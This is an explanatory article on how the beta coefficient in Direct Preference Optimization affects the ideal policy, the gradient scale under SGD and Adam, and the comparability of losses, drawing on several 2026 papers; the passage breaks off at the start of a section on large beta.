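# The beta parameter in Direct Preference Optimization: what happens when it is too small or too large, and how to choose it

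## What beta means in the DPO objective

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to human judgements, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with a high reward. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons with a classification loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

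The DPO loss contains a positive coefficient, beta, which is usually described as controlling how far the model may move from its starting point. This description comes from the derivation of the loss and holds exactly only under the derivation's assumptions.

### Preference pairs, policies and KL divergence

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winner and loser). A language model assigns each possible response to a prompt a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (the word fragments that make up its text). This probability distribution over responses is called a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. DPO involves two policies. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, which has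 usually been fine-tuned on example answers already.

Whole responses have tiny probabilities, so it is easier to work with their natural logarithms, which are measured in nats. A difference of 1 nat between two responses' log-probabilities means one is about 2.7 times as probable as the other, and a difference of 10 nats means it is about 22,000 times as probable.

DPO also needs an assumption about how annotators choose, and takes it from the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use to infer the strength of players from the results of their games. Each response has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference between the two scores:

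$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred 50 per cent of the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response is preferred 73 per cent of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88 per cent. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

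The last ingredient is a measure of how far the policy has moved. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence of the policy from the reference is

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

One can estimate the KL divergence of the policy from the reference by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the difference, in nats, between each response's log probability under the policy and under the reference. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Because the average is over responses sampled from the policy, a response that the policy almost never produces contributes almost nothing, however much training has changed its probability.

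### From the penalised objective to the loss

RLHF looks for a policy that earns a high reward without straying far from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Beta is the amount of reward the objective subtracts for each nat of KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

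This problem has an exact solution, which takes a few lines to find. Both terms average over responses from the same policy, so for one prompt they combine into the expectation of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by beta and reversing the sign turns the task into minimising the expectation of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$, which is the same as the logarithm of $\pi$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$. That divisor would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all responses. It does not, so one divides it by its sum,

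$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

and subtracts $\log Z(x)$ to compensate. What remains to minimise is a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the normalised distribution, minus a term that does not depend on $\pi$ at all. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

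The ideal policy is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted. Before normalisation, each extra unit of reward multiplies a response's probability by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at a beta of 1 and about 22,000 at a beta of 0.1. As beta grows without limit, this factor tends to 1 and the ideal policy tends to the reference policy. As beta approaches zero, all the probability moves to whichever response has the highest reward. With the reward held fixed, lowering beta never brings the ideal policy closer to the reference.

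The formula is hard to use as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading the equation in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels, and the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the two policies. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and adjusts $\pi_\theta$ to maximize the probability of the annotators' recorded choices.

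The loss is short once the log-probabilities have a name of their own. The margin, which Kruzhilov (2026) writes as $\Delta$ in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, is

$$\Delta = G(\pi_\theta) - G(\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad G(\pi) = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

where $G$ is a policy's log-probability gap between the two responses. The loss on one pair is

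$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta)$$

Delta is how much larger the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses is under the policy than under the reference model, measured in nats. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is called the implicit reward of a response because it replaces the score from a separate reward model in RLHF. The implicit reward margin is the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, which equals beta times Delta.

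Four log-probabilities are enough to compute the loss. Suppose the reference gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −115, while the partly trained policy gives them −122 and −125. The gap between chosen and rejected has gone from −5 to +3, so Delta is 8 nats. At a beta of 0.1, the implicit reward margin is 0.8 and the loss is 0.37. At a beta of 0.01, the same policy has a margin of 0.08 and a loss of 0.65, barely below the 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) at which every DPO run starts, when Delta is zero. The loss fell even though both responses became less probable. Lambert describes this pattern, in which both probabilities fall but the rejected response's falls further, as typical of DPO.

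The KL penalty no longer appears in this formula. DPO training doesn't sample responses from the policy or compute its KL divergence, and beta only multiplies Delta. Beta is connected to the KL divergence only through the ideal optimum, which assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

Beta does not restrict which preferences the policy can express. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any positive beta and any reward function, some policy has an implicit reward that matches the reward function up to a constant for each prompt, provided the reference gives every response some probability. Beta only changes how many nats of log-probability the policy needs to express a preference of a given strength.

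The Bradley-Terry formula above assumes a fixed amount of randomness in annotators' choices. Kruzhilov makes this randomness explicit as a scale $s_a$, so that a preference has probability $\sigma((r_w - r_l)/s_a)$. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL penalty, the coefficient in the DPO loss is then $\beta = \lambda/s_a$. A smaller beta can therefore reflect a weaker penalty or noisier annotators, and one cannot tell which from the preference data without a convention that fixes the unit of reward. The usual convention sets $s_a$ to 1, which makes beta equal to the weight of the penalty.

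### The ideal margin, and why it is not the KL divergence

Suppose that many annotators see the same pair and a fraction $p$ of them prefers the response labelled as chosen. The average loss on the pair is then

$$-p \log \sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Its derivative with respect to Delta is $\beta\,(\sigma(\beta\Delta) - p)$, which is zero when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = p$. Solving for Delta gives the ideal margin:

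$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The annotators' split determines the product of beta and the margin Delta, so halving beta doubles the margin the policy needs to reproduce that split.

In the simplest example, a prompt has two responses, the reference gives each a probability of one half, and annotators prefer the first 75 per cent of the time. The odds $p/(1-p)$ are 3, so the ideal policy makes the first response $3^{1/\beta}$ times as probable as the second. The following values come from the formulas above.

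| Beta | Ideal margin (nats) | Probability ratio, chosen to rejected | Probability of the chosen response | KL divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 1.25 | 0.555 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.131 |
| 0.1 | 10.99 | 3^10 = 59,049 | 0.99998 | 0.6929 |
| 0.01 | 109.9 | 3^100, about 5 × 10^47 | 1 − 2 × 10^−48 | 0.6931 |

At a beta of 1, the policy reproduces the annotators' split exactly, but at 0.1 it almost never gives the response that a quarter of them preferred. The labels are the same in both cases, so the policy's near-certainty at 0.1 comes from the weaker penalty for diverging from the reference model.

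Delta measures a shift from the reference, so the outcome also depends on the reference's own probabilities. If the reference had made the rejected response 1,000 times as probable as the chosen one, the ideal policy at a beta of 1 would still make the rejected response 333 times as probable. At a beta of 0.1, it would make the chosen response 59 times as probable as the rejected one.

The KL divergence in the last column of the table cannot exceed the logarithm of 2, about 0.693 nats, because the reference is uniform over two responses. It reaches that maximum when the policy always gives the same response. Lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore adds 99 nats to the margin but only about 0.0002 nats to the KL divergence. A real language model can diverge much further from its reference because it has many more possible responses, and the maximum divergence is set by the response that is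 least probable under the reference. If the reference gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of one half, a policy that always produces that response has a divergence of 139 nats.

Even so, in a real model Delta can be large while the KL divergence stays small. If training pushes a rejected response from a probability of one in a million to one in a trillion and spreads the freed probability evenly over everything else, Delta goes up by almost 14 nats. The KL divergence is only about a millionth of a nat, because the policy hardly ever wrote that response before training. A large margin on the training pairs is therefore weak evidence that the model's ordinary output has changed, and finding out whether it has requires sampling from the model.

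When the annotators are unanimous, $p$ equals 1 and the ideal margin is infinite at every beta. If a dataset contains each pair once, with a single label, this is true of every pair considered on its own. A finite optimum can then exist only because the model shares parameters across pairs, so fitting one label can worsen the fit to a conflicting label on a similar pair. Without such conflicts, the loss can always go a little lower, and where Delta stops depends on the training run (such as its length and learning rate) as well as on beta.

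### The sentiment experiment and the usual reading of beta

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO in a setting where they could measure both the reward and the KL divergence. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, an early OpenAI language model, on IMDb film reviews, then gave it the first two to eight tokens of a review to continue with positive sentiment. They used an existing sentiment classifier as the true reward. For each of 25,000 openings, they sampled four continuations and formed all six possible pairs, 150,000 in total, then used the classifier to pick the more positive continuation in each pair.

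The original DPO paper compares DPO at beta values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 with several simpler methods and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, at target KL values of 3, 6, 9 and 12. Across the 22 runs, it reports each policy's average reward and average KL divergence over whole responses, measured on a set of test prompts after every 100 training steps until convergence. Plotting reward against divergence shows how much reward each method obtains for a given amount of divergence. DPO obtained the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that had direct access to the true reward.

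This is good evidence that DPO trades divergence for reward efficiently, at least on a task this small, but it is much weaker evidence about beta. Rafailov and colleagues varied beta as a setting for the policy's "conservativeness", which already assumes that beta controls deviation. They report a single frontier for DPO, without separate KL divergences for each beta. The frontier also mixes checkpoints from different stages of training, so a given divergence could come from a low beta early in a run or a higher beta later on. The sweep goes no lower than 0.05, and they don't mention changing the learning rate between values. The results are consistent with a small beta permitting more deviation, but they don't isolate that effect.

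The idea has nevertheless become the standard account. Rafailov and colleagues introduce beta as the parameter that controls deviation from the reference policy, and in a comment in their published code they describe it as the strength of the KL penalty. Lambert goes further, writing that beta sets the KL divergence explicitly because DPO steps towards the exact solution for that beta. *Linear-DPO* (2026), a paper on image generators, gives much the same account.

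*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reads beta the opposite way, treating a larger beta as stronger pressure to optimise the preferences and so as a weaker tie to the reference. This is wrong for the ideal optimum, where a larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference. The paper's reading may still describe some training runs, because beta also multiplies the gradient and so affects how fast the policy learns. Kruzhilov varied beta at a fixed learning rate and found that the KL divergence first rose and then fell as beta increased.

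The standard account therefore needs to be stated so that an experiment can refute it. In that form, it claims that lowering beta anywhere in its range increases the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference, provided the model, the data and all other training settings stay fixed.

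## How beta scales the gradient, and what the optimizer makes of it

Training starts at the reference model, where Delta is zero for every pair. An optimizer then changes the parameters in small steps based on the gradient of the loss, rather than solving for the ideal policy directly. Whether a lower beta takes the policy further from the reference therefore depends on both where the ideal optimum lies and how beta affects these steps.

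### The two factors in the gradient

The loss on one pair, $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, is the same as $\log(1 + e^{-\beta\Delta})$. Its derivative with respect to Delta is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\frac{e^{-\beta\Delta}}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The minus sign means that a step which lowers the loss raises Delta. The size of the gradient is beta, which stays fixed throughout training, times the sigmoid $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The sigmoid starts at one half, falls towards zero as Delta grows, and rises towards one if Delta becomes negative.

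The gradient vanishes at both ends of the range of beta, because the prefactor is tiny at small values and the sigmoid saturates at large ones. At a beta of 0.001, the gradient starts at 0.0005 and has fallen only to 0.000475 when Delta reaches 100 nats. At a beta of 1, it starts at 0.5 and has fallen to 0.00005 by the time Delta reaches 10 nats.

The gradient with respect to the model's parameters is this derivative times the gradient of Delta. Because the reference model is frozen, the gradient of Delta is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, which doesn't contain beta. For a single pair, beta therefore changes the size of the loss gradient but not its direction. Across many pairs, beta can also change the overall direction, because it affects how much weight the sigmoid gives each pair relative to the others.

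This is why changing beta is not the same as multiplying the loss by a constant. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves this for datasets in which each pair has its own beta. Its betas run from 0.03 to 0.3. When Delta is zero, a pair with a beta of 0.3 has ten times the gradient of a pair with a beta of 0.03. The two gradients are equal when both margins are about 10.4 nats, and at 20 nats the pair with the smaller beta has about 14 times the gradient of the other. Because the ratio changes with the margin, no fixed weight on the loss can reproduce it.

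Kruzhilov shows that the prefactor appears for any loss of the form $-\log F(\beta\Delta)$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the noise in annotators' choices, so it doesn't come from the Bradley-Terry model. It also appears in several variants of DPO. IPO has the opposite dependence. It replaces the logistic loss with the squared loss $(\Delta - 1/(2\beta))^2$, whose gradient at the start is $-1/\beta$, so a smaller beta makes the first steps larger.

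### A model of where training stops

Kruzhilov uses the gradient formula to estimate how large Delta becomes before training effectively ends. The model assumes that updates on a pair become negligible once the size of the gradient falls below a tolerance, tau. This single number stands for several things that bring a real run to a halt: the noise from random batches, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \tau$ and solving for Delta gives

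$$\Delta_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

The condition on the right comes from the start of training, when the gradient is $\beta/2$. The gradient never exceeds this value while $\Delta$ is positive, so if $\beta/2$ is below $\tau$, training never starts. The dead zone is therefore the range of betas below $2\tau$.

Above the dead zone, raising beta has two opposing effects on the stopping margin. The logarithm grows because a stronger initial gradient takes longer to fall to the tolerance, while the factor $1/\beta$ shrinks because the sigmoid saturates at a smaller Delta. The first effect is larger until beta reaches about $4.6\tau$, where the stopping margin peaks at about $0.28/\tau$ nats. When beta is well above this value, the margin declines roughly as $\log(\beta/\tau)/\beta$, which is slower than $1/\beta$ because the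 logarithm keeps growing.

The table below shows the stopping margin for a tau of 0.0006, which puts the end of the dead zone at 0.0012 and the peak at about 0.0028. The last two columns show Kruzhilov's measurements from a set of training runs.

| Beta | Predicted stopping margin (nats) | Measured mean margin (nats) | Measured KL divergence per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | none (dead zone) | 28 | 0.35 |
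| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0028 (peak) | 464 | 152 (at 0.0025 and at 0.003) | 1.0 (at 0.0025 and at 0.003) |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 22 at 0.075, 15 at 0.2 | 0.07 at 0.075, 0.02 at 0.2 |

### The HelpSteer3 runs

The measurements come from training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 36,000 human preference pairs from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset. Kruzhilov used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. Halving the gradient therefore halves the step, so the prefactor scales the step directly. Only beta changed between runs. Each run lasted six epochs (passes through the data) with a peak learning rate of 0.0002.

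The first logged gradients confirm the formula. Their average size divided by beta varied by only about 2 per cent across a twentyfold range of beta, from 0.0005 to 0.01.

Each reduction in beta from 0.3 to 0.0025 increased the KL divergence after training, as the standard account predicts. This range spans more than a factor of 100 and includes most values used in practice. But as beta fell further, from 0.0025 to 0.0005, the divergence fell from 1.00 to 0.04 nats per token. The standard account, as stated above, is therefore wrong that lowering beta always increases the divergence.

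The tolerance model reproduces the rise and fall of the curve, but it is easy to overrate. Kruzhilov estimated tau from the position of the measured peak, and a second estimate from the shape of the same curve was about 6 per cent higher. Kruzhilov notes that this agreement tests only internal consistency. The predicted margins are also about three times the measured means over most of the range. Kruzhilov treats the prediction as a ceiling for a single idealised pair, whereas the measurements are averages over 1,920 validation pairs with very different margins.

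The dead zone is the weakest part of the fit. A beta of 0.001 lies inside it, yet that run reached a KL divergence of 0.35 nats per token, more than the run at 0.02 (0.29). Kruzhilov acknowledges that the dead zone is not absolute, and the reported numbers suggest that the runs inside it were slow rather than stuck. One SGD step changes Delta by about

$$\eta\, g^2 \beta\, \sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

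where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the length of the gradient of Delta with respect to the parameters. The factor $g$ is squared because it affects both how far the parameters move and how much Delta responds. While $\beta\Delta$ is small, the sigmoid stays near one half. Kruzhilov measured $g$ for whole batches at about 250 early in training, and the learning rates of all 9,078 steps add up to 0.908. Adding up the steps gives a final Delta of 28 nats at a beta of 0.001 and 14 nats at 0.0005. The measured means were 28 and 16.

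A limited number of steps can even produce a peak without any tolerance. If $g$ stays constant and $H$ is the sum of the learning rates, adding up the steps gives

$$\beta\Delta + e^{\beta\Delta} - 1 = \beta^2 g^2 H$$

For a fixed $H$, $\Delta$ is largest at the beta for which $\beta\Delta$ ends at exactly 2. At smaller betas the steps are too weak for $\beta\Delta$ to reach 2, and at larger ones the sigmoid shrinks the gradient for much of the training. With $g$ held at 250, this calculation puts the peak at a beta of about 0.012, roughly four times the measured value, although it fits the slow runs well. The tolerance model, which is fitted to the peak, fails for the slow runs.

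The distinction matters in practice because longer training or a higher learning rate can fix a slow run. Another of Kruzhilov's experiments supports this. It trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using SGD at five times the learning rate of the HelpSteer3 runs. With a beta of 0.001, the gradients surged late in training, and the model ended up separating chosen from rejected responses better than it did with a beta of 0.01. The model and data also differed from those in the HelpSteer3 runs, so the learning rate may not be the only reason.

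All these results come from one author, Kruzhilov, who trained models of 2.7 to 4 billion parameters with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The derivative with respect to Delta is exact for any model, but the positions of the dead zone and the peak depend on $g$, the learning rate and the length of training, so 0.0028 can't be assumed to hold in another set-up. The sweep also has only two runs at each of several betas, and only one each at 0.2 and 0.3.

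### What Adam changes

Most developers train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW rather than SGD. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so a parameter whose gradients are consistently small still takes steps of normal size. To avoid dividing by zero, Adam adds a tiny constant, epsilon, to the divisor. Epsilon defaults to $10^{-8}$ in PyTorch, the library Kruzhilov used.

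This division removes the prefactor. Write a parameter's gradient as $\beta h$, where $h$ contains everything except the prefactor. If $m$ is the running average of $h$ and $v$ is the running average of $h^2$, the step is

$$-\eta\,\frac{\beta m}{\beta\sqrt{v} + \epsilon} = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon/\beta}$$

As long as $\epsilon/\beta$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{v}$, the prefactor has no effect on the step. When beta is so small that $\epsilon/\beta$ dominates the divisor, the step becomes proportional to beta, as under SGD. The crossover is at $\beta = \epsilon/\sqrt{v}$, where the step is half its full size.

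Kruzhilov estimated the crossover from the training logs of two runs. At the start of training it was about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ for a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model trained on HH-RLHF, and about $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ for Qwen3-4B trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled comparisons. Commonly used betas, from 0.01 to 0.2, are far above both values. Even at a beta of 0.01, epsilon would have shortened the first steps by only about 0.1 per cent in the Mamba-2 run and less than 0.01 per cent in the Qwen run. Raising epsilon above its default raises the crossover in proportion.

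The crossover also falls during training, as the policy changes and $h$ tends to grow. By the end of the two runs, its estimated value had fallen to $1.8 \times 10^{-9}$ in one and $4.4 \times 10^{-8}$ in the other. Adam therefore fails to cancel a very small prefactor mainly at the start of training, before the policy has changed.

Kruzhilov also trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with AdamW at betas of $10^{-8}$, $7 \times 10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$. The run at $10^{-3}$ learned clearly, while the others stayed close to the reference model. A stalled region therefore exists under AdamW, but the crossover formula doesn't fully explain it. At a beta of $10^{-6}$, the formula gives first steps of about 60 per cent of full size, which seems too large to keep the KL divergence near zero for six epochs. Part of the discrepancy may come from estimating $\sqrt{v}$ as an average over parameters,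 because their gradients vary widely in size and epsilon shortens the steps most where the gradients are smallest. The estimate is best read as an order of magnitude.

Adam can't fully cancel the effect of the sigmoid, which changes during training and differs between pairs. Two Adam runs with DPO betas of 0.01 and 0.1 take almost identical first steps, but once Delta reaches 20 nats, the sigmoid is 0.45 in the first run and 0.12 in the second. Adam divides by the size of recent gradients, which offsets part of any decline that all pairs share. It can't restore the balance between pairs, because it only receives their combined gradient. With the larger beta, pairs with a small or negative margin therefore dominate the update.

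Under Adam, the dead zone moves far below the betas that developers normally use. Within the usual range, the main remaining effect of a larger beta is earlier saturation. This agrees with the standard account, in which a smaller beta lets Delta grow further before the gradient fades. Kruzhilov also writes that Adam largely removes the effect of the prefactor in this range. However, the densely sampled curve comes from SGD, so this part of the argument rests mostly on the algebra.

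### Why losses at different betas cannot be compared

The DPO loss depends on beta and Delta only through their product, so policies with different Deltas can have the same loss if their betas also differ. For example, a policy with a Delta of 100 nats at a beta of 0.01 has a loss of 0.313, and so does a policy with a Delta of 50 nats at a beta of 0.02.

Kruzhilov found the same thing in full training runs of Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with SGD. The first setting used a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001. The second doubled beta and halved the learning rate, which kept their product the same. These are the results after six epochs, averaged over four runs of each setting.

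| | Beta 0.01, learning rate 0.001 | Beta 0.02, learning rate 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation DPO loss | 0.5210 | 0.5219 |
| KL divergence per token (nats) | 0.814 | 0.278 |
| Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (per cent) | 48.6 | 62.4 |

From the end of the first epoch, the validation losses never differed by more than about 0.005, but the run with the smaller beta had moved about three times as far from the reference in KL divergence, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was about 14 percentage points lower. AlpacaEval 2 has a judge model compare a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the length-controlled score corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. The judge here was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rather than the benchmark's usual one, so the scores can be compared with each other but not with published AlpacaEval results. The run with the smaller beta also scored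 one to two points lower on IFEval, which checks by program whether a model has followed instructions such as a word limit.

The losses converge because the run with the larger beta slows down sooner. With the product of beta and the learning rate fixed, each step changes the margin $\Delta$ by an amount proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, and nothing else that affects this amount differs between the two runs. At first the sigmoid is near one half in both, so the margins grow at a similar pace and $\beta\Delta$ is larger in the run with the larger beta. That run therefore saturates sooner, and the other catches up in $\beta\Delta$. When both have slowed at the same value of $\beta\Delta$, they have the same loss but different margins.

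This reasoning treats $g$ as constant and ignores interactions between pairs, so the losses need not coincide. They did coincide again in single runs on HelpSteer3, where the KL divergences differed about tenfold, and with a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model, where they differed six- to eightfold. On HH-RLHF, with betas of 0.005 and 0.015, the validation losses differed by up to 0.03 and the training losses stayed apart, while the KL divergences still differed by a factor of two to three.

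Comparing losses is just as misleading when only beta changes. As beta approaches zero, the loss approaches 0.693 whatever the policy has learned. At a beta of $10^{-6}$, even a margin of 1,000 nats on every pair would lower the loss only to 0.6926. A flat loss curve at a very small beta therefore doesn't show that the policy has stalled. Similarly, a sweep that selects the beta with the lowest validation loss may simply select a large one. In Adam runs on HelpSteer3, the validation loss was lowest at a beta of 0.015, although the policy had changed less in that run than in those with smaller betas.

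Kruzhilov avoids this problem by evaluating every run with the same formula, $-\log\sigma$ of the policy's own log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses, with a fixed scale of 1. This makes runs comparable, but the formula only measures how strongly the policy separates the pairs.

### A loss without the prefactor

The simplest way to remove the prefactor is to divide the loss by beta. Kruzhilov also subtracts a constant so that the loss starts at zero:

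$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

This function is called the centered softplus. Its gradient starts at one half for every beta, so beta now determines only how soon a pair saturates. Under the tolerance model, the stopping margin becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}$, which falls steadily as beta increases, with no dead zone or peak. Training losses also differ more between betas. In one UltraFeedback comparison, they ended at −17.5 for a beta of 0.01 and −9.0 for 0.02, whereas the standard losses had been almost identical.

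As beta grows without bound, the new loss becomes zero for any pair with a positive Delta and $-\Delta$ for any pair with a negative one, so training only corrects pairs that have moved the wrong way. As beta approaches zero, the loss becomes $-\Delta/2$. Its gradient is then the same however large the margin already is, so nothing in the loss limits the margin. Kruzhilov found training less stable at a beta of zero than at any positive value.

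For any fixed positive beta, dividing the loss by beta and subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy minimises it. Kruzhilov says this, and adds that the normalised loss needn't outperform standard DPO with a well-chosen learning rate. Under SGD, the two are the same algorithm if the learning rate for the normalised loss is beta times the learning rate for the standard loss. Results from eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3 at a beta of 0.01 were consistent with this. The length-controlled win rates were 54.7 per cent for the standard loss and 55.5 per cent for the normalised one, and there was no statistically significant difference on any measure, though eight pairs are too few to rule out a small effect.

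With Adam at ordinary values of beta, the normalised loss should change training very little, because Adam cancels the prefactor. The main benefit is that loss curves can be compared across runs. Under SGD, or at extremely small values of beta, the normalised loss also keeps the size of the first steps from changing with beta.

In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 propose new preference losses and tested about 100 of them. In their preferred loss, a blend of a logistic and an exponential function, beta affected both the shape of the loss and the penalty for leaving the reference model. Training struggled to converge at betas of 0.01 and below and of 2.5 and above, possibly because the search had used only 0.05. The researchers suggest giving future losses several parameters that developers can tune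 separately. These failures don't show where standard DPO breaks down, because they come from a different loss, whose gradient can even point the wrong way near the start.

### Why papers describe beta in opposite ways

Many papers describe a large beta as strong regularisation, meaning a strong pull towards the reference. *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on weighting individual tokens in DPO, shares this view and calls small betas aggressive. Its results are consistent with that description, since standard DPO performed best at a beta of about 0.02 and lost almost all its performance at the most aggressive setting. *TPO* (2024), which extends DPO to trees of reasoning steps, also treats a smaller beta as a looser constraint. When it tested standard DPO with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the average score on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 50.9 to 51.8 per cent as beta fell from 0.5 to 0.01. But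 a gain of less than one point is weak evidence about how far the policy moved, and the scores alone cannot establish the paper's explanation for the gain.

Other papers describe a large beta as strong pressure to satisfy the preferences. *The Viscosity of Logic* uses the term this way, and He and colleagues write that larger values enforce stronger updates while smaller ones keep the policy closer to the reference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reasons that a large beta requires a large margin, so the policy has to move aggressively. That reasoning is mistaken, because a larger beta requires a smaller Delta for a preference of the same strength.

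The view that a larger beta pushes the policy harder is correct for the prefactor. At the start of training, a larger beta gives a larger gradient, and under SGD it gives a larger step. Over whole SGD runs with betas below the peak, the policy also ends up further from the reference as beta increases. Under Adam, this view is wrong when all pairs share a single beta, unless that beta is so small that Adam's epsilon matters.

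The regularisation reading holds for the ideal optimum, for SGD runs with betas above the peak, and for the effect of saturation under Adam. Most published DPO runs use Adam and betas of 0.01 or more, so this reading is usually the better guide to where a run will end up. It is a poor guide to the first steps, whose size doesn't depend on beta under Adam and grows with beta under SGD.

The disagreement is sharpest when each pair has its own beta. He and colleagues give a larger beta to pairs in which one response is clearly better, so that those pairs have more influence. Beta-DPO, which adjusts beta during training, also uses larger betas for pairs with a large gap, but for the opposite reason. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the aim is to prevent overly aggressive updates on such pairs and to allow more assertive ones where the gap is small.

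Both reasons can be right at different stages of the same run. Early on, a pair with a beta of 0.3 has ten times the influence of a pair with a beta of 0.03. This is true even under Adam, which rescales the batch's combined gradient without changing the proportions within it. Once both margins have passed about 10 nats, the pair with the smaller beta has more influence. A larger beta speeds up learning on a pair at first but ends it sooner.

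One published sweep seems to contradict the reading of beta as a regulariser when beta is large. Lu and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with a GPT-2 model and betas from 0.025 to 1, and they report that DPO had a higher KL divergence and a lower reward at 0.5 and 1. If that is accurate, neither the ideal optimum nor saturation explains it. But a few lines later they say the rewards at those same two betas increased, which is inconsistent, and they leave out runs that didn't converge. The experiment needs to be repeated, with the KL divergence listed for each beta, before the result can count against the usual pattern.

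## Large beta: why the model stays close to its starting point

With a large beta, the policy's answers may stay almost the same as the reference model's even when the training logs look healthy. The loss can fall quickly, and the implicit-reward accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive Delta) can climb well above 50 per cent.

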